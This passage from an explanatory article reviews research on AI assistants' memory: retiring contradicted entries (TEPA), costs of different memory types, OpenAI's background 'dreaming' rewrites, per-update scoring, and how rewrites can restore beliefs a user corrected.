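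| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0.21 |
| Latest entry wins | 0.21 |
| None | 0.31 |
| Clears everything after a failure | 0.80 |
| Resets at each change, which it knows in advance | 0.81 |
| Retires contradicted entries (TEPA) | 0.95 |

The memory that kept everything did worse than no memory because the agent kept retrieving the tool that used to work. The latest-entry-wins memory did just as badly because it saved only successes. After the old tool stopped working, the agent kept choosing it and failing, so the old success remained the latest entry.

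TEPA counts failures against the entry instead. If s outcomes have supported an entry and f have contradicted it, the method estimates the entry's validity as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and retires it when the estimate falls below 0.3. On its own this would be far too slow, since an entry with 20 successes behind it would survive 48 failures. A second rule looks only at recent outcomes and retires the entry when fewer than 34% of them were successes, provided there are at least three. The agent still failed at some of the first tasks after the change, then recovered. Retired entries go into an archive, where developers can inspect them and from which the agent can bring them back.

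A user who keeps rejecting meat-free restaurants without saying why gives her assistant only indirect evidence that she now eats meat. If she says "I eat meat now", simply overwriting the old entry is enough. On the benchmark where newer facts were stated explicitly, TEPA and latest-entry-wins both scored 89.0%.

Zhou and colleagues also work out when an outdated memory is worse than none. Let x be the chance that the software retrieves a stale entry, y the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit of everything in memory that is still true. Memory does net harm when

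x · y > b

If the software retrieves the stale entry 80% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, the rest of the memory has to raise the success rate by 40 percentage points to offset the resulting failures.

The results for user preferences were less impressive. After the preferences reversed, an agent that kept everything in memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one with no memory and 87.2% for one using a fuller version of TEPA. Over the whole test, the fuller version beat no memory by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Retiring stale preferences stopped the memory from doing harm, but there was no sign in this test that having a memory helped.

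The fuller version tests each new belief on a few sample tasks before relying on it. This works for beliefs about a software tool, but an assistant can test the belief that someone is vegetarian only by trying it on that person.

The method also depends on labels, because software can retire "User is vegetarian" only if it files "User eats meat" under the same label, such as "diet". A step in a skill file that reads "Order from the meat-free menu" would probably have a different label and stay in memory. In these experiments, fixed rules supplied the labels, and the tests with changing tools and preferences used simple deterministic programs instead of a language model. On benchmark questions that required combining several facts, TEPA got 4% right.

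### Overwriting compared with accumulating

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested whether language models act on updated facts and measured what each kind of memory costs. Their agents worked in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A simulated user might agree to a partial refund in one session and change the amount in a later one. The agent then had to issue the refund and could get the right amount only from memory. The success rates below are the lowest and highest of the three domains. The costs come from easier customer-support tasks and include the model calls that maintain the memory.

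| Memory | Success with updated facts | Cost per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0.46 |
| List of facts, overwritten when they change | 75–100% | $0.66 |
| Search over past sessions | 35–70% | $0.73 |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 70–100% | $0.95 |
| List of facts plus search | 50–80% | $1.11 |
| Full transcripts | 95–100% | $1.26 |

Search did badly because it returned old and new values side by side, with nothing to show which was current. Adding search to the list of facts made the list less reliable, since search brought back values the list had already overwritten. Full transcripts handled updates well because the agent could see the order of events, but they cost the most.

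The agent model here was GPT-4.1 mini, and each success rate comes from only 50 sessions, not all of which needed memory. When Mishra and Mishra added two other models and more runs, the success rate of search on updated facts ranged from 30% to 95%, while the rates for the two kinds of memory that overwrite stayed between 70% and 100%. Each series of related sessions contained only four to six sessions, probably too few for a rewritten summary to decay as the lessons did in the visual-puzzle experiments.

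A correct memory didn't guarantee a correct action. Search found the latest value in 55 tasks, but the agent used it in only 30 of them. The step that writes entries also lost information. In IT operations, the list of facts scored 100% on tasks needing several facts when hand-written patterns extracted the facts, but 40% when a language model did.

The most expensive memory costs 60 cents more per 1,000 sessions than the cheapest. Half a minute of a user's time is worth far more than the fraction of a cent this adds to each session, so a user would gladly pay for the more reliable memory. A company with hundreds of millions of users might not find the extra cost worthwhile.

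### OpenAI's dreaming

The computation required delayed background revision at that scale. OpenAI offered dreaming to paying ChatGPT users first, and extended it to free users after cutting the computation needed to serve them to about a fifth.

OpenAI developed dreaming in response to problems with the saved-memories list of April 2024. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and according to OpenAI it relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. In the donated histories, explicit requests appear to have been rare among those cues. Entries also tended to go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, which drew on past chats in the background, but it never worked well enough to replace the list. The June 2026 version, Dreaming V3, is more capable and builds on the same idea.

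Dreaming combines information from many conversations and revises it as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The user then gets dinner suggestions near home again without having to correct the memory, which saves effort compared with the old list.

Changing the tense can also introduce an error. If the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, a system that relied only on the date would replace a plan that was once accurate with a visit that never happened. An expiry date would be safer in this case, because the system would remove the plan without asserting anything new. OpenAI doesn't explain what evidence the system needs before it records a planned event as having happened.

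The company evaluated three abilities and compared the 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on each:

- Carrying facts forward, such as knowing which camera a user means by "my photography setup".
- Following preferences, such as offering vegetarian dishes to a vegetarian who asks for help with meal preparation.
- Staying current, with questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed.

OpenAI reports improvement in all three, with a "substantial lift" in staying current. The measures are sensible, but a system could pass the vegetarian test by never dropping a preference, which is what the former vegetarian's assistant does. The announcement's text describes no test of how often a rewrite makes a true memory false, or of whether a user's correction survives later rewrites. It also omits how often the process runs, whether it keeps earlier versions, and how it resolves contradictions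 between old chats.

### Checking each rewrite

Developers can train a model to rewrite its memory more carefully. Training usually rewards the model when its final answer is right, which gives little information about which of many updates caused a mistake. The answer can also be right despite a bad edit that matters only later. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) scores every update separately.

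In one training method, an agent reads a long text or conversation in pieces, and after each piece it can add, revise or delete memory entries. The agent proposes several updates from the same starting point. A second language model receives the new text, the edits and the affected entries, and scores each update on whether it records the important new information, keeps valid old entries and adds only supported statements. Training then makes the highest-scoring update more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

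Compared with the best competing system on each measure, the trained agent left out 40.1% less information, corrupted 79.1% fewer entries and fabricated 50.0% fewer. In a typical corruption, one competing system placed Voltaire in the 17th century although its source text linked him with the 18th. The reductions are relative, so many errors may remain.

The checking model accepts support from either the new text or the existing memory. If the existing memory contains the false entry "User is vegetarian", an update that adds "Needs hotels with a vegetarian breakfast" could pass as well supported. TRUSTMEM should make an agent less likely to damage its own notes, but it has no specific way to find errors that predate the update.

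*KEEPER* shows how such an error can persist. In the kitchen episode described earlier, one observation contradicted the agent's beliefs about both the room and the pot. The next update corrected only the belief about the room, and that mistake later returned. The agent never corrected the false claim about the pot, which became vague and finally dropped out of the memory.

The paper calls this persistence "self-consistency bias". The model writes each new memory partly from the previous one, so a claim can recur simply because it was there before. Repetition in a user's summary, even month after month, therefore doesn't confirm the claim.

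The researchers picked this one episode afterwards, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. They also tried four additions to the agent's training. Teaching it to predict a reward linked to progress on the task raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0, but nobody measured whether false claims became less persistent. Getting rid of errors is easy if the agent also forgets true facts, so a fair test has to count both the errors removed and the true facts lost.

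### Changes that the user only implies

People rarely tell an assistant that a stored memory is out of date. A former vegetarian is more likely to mention the steak she cooked on Sunday than to say that her diet has changed.

Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026), an article on an AI-written commentary site, reports the results of a study of nine models on 27,720 items. When users said outright that a preference had changed, the models followed the change almost perfectly. When an event only implied the change, the models were right 2.2–13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. That is worse than guessing, so the models must have systematically favoured the old preference.

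More computation didn't solve the problem, and the models hadn't simply lost track of a long text. Models that correctly worked out what the event meant for the user were no more likely to act on it than models that hadn't. Framing the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation mattered much more. It raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but the models then began to override preferences users had stated explicitly.

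Barlark carries a warning that it may be wrong, and its account is second-hand, so it deserves some caution. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a separate study, points in the same direction. It found that people want an assistant to rely less on a preference that has become uncertain or has changed, but current models mostly exploit it anyway. Models were good at picking a suitable response from a list but much worse at writing one, with a gap of over 35% when the preference was uncertain or revised. Targeted training helped, so developers may be able to change this behavior.

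A background process faces the same difficulty when it reads old chats. In some of the 1,200 dialogues in *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches from one preference to another, say from jazz to rock, and later remarks that she is still thinking about jazz when she compares options. The researchers count this remark as a reminder of the old preference, not a change back, though they acknowledge that the final question includes no instruction to read it that way.

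### When rewriting undoes a correction

Background revision could therefore make corrections less likely to last. Suppose the former vegetarian corrects her summary but keeps her old chats. The next rewrite may draw on a dozen conversations about meat-free cooking and only one correction. If the system gives more weight to the conversations, it will restore "User is vegetarian" without notifying her.

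Nobody has published a measurement of how often a rewrite restores a corrected belief, but even a small risk adds up over many rewrites. If each nightly rewrite had a 2% chance of restoring the old belief, a correction would have a 55% chance of lasting a month. In under three weeks, its chance of surviving would fall below the 70% assumed for the former vegetarian. A company could measure the real figure by correcting beliefs in test accounts, leaving the old chats in place and running the rewriting for a few simulated months.

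Rewriting also makes an error harder to trace. An entry in a list has a date, and someone can look for the chat it came from, but a sentence in a rewritten summary may draw on ten chats and an earlier version of itself. If the system discards earlier versions, neither the user nor the developer can tell whether the user's correction failed to save or a later rewrite removed it. These problems come from rewriting without keeping a record. TEPA's archive and the version history in Anthropic's memory service show that software can replace a belief and still keep the old one for inspection. An assistant could show the user what changed since the last visit, which would usually be a few lines instead of the whole memory.

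The system could mark corrections as the user's own words and forbid background rewrites from changing them. That would stop old chats from outweighing a correction, but the correction itself can go out of date. If a user told the assistant she was no longer vegetarian, then became vegetarian again and mentioned only that she had given away her steak knives, the assistant would keep recommending steakhouses. Her remark is too weak to justify overwriting the correction but strong enough to justify asking her about it. She would then have to answer an occasional question, when the assistant has some evidence that the answer has changed, instead of confirming every entry on the day it is saved.
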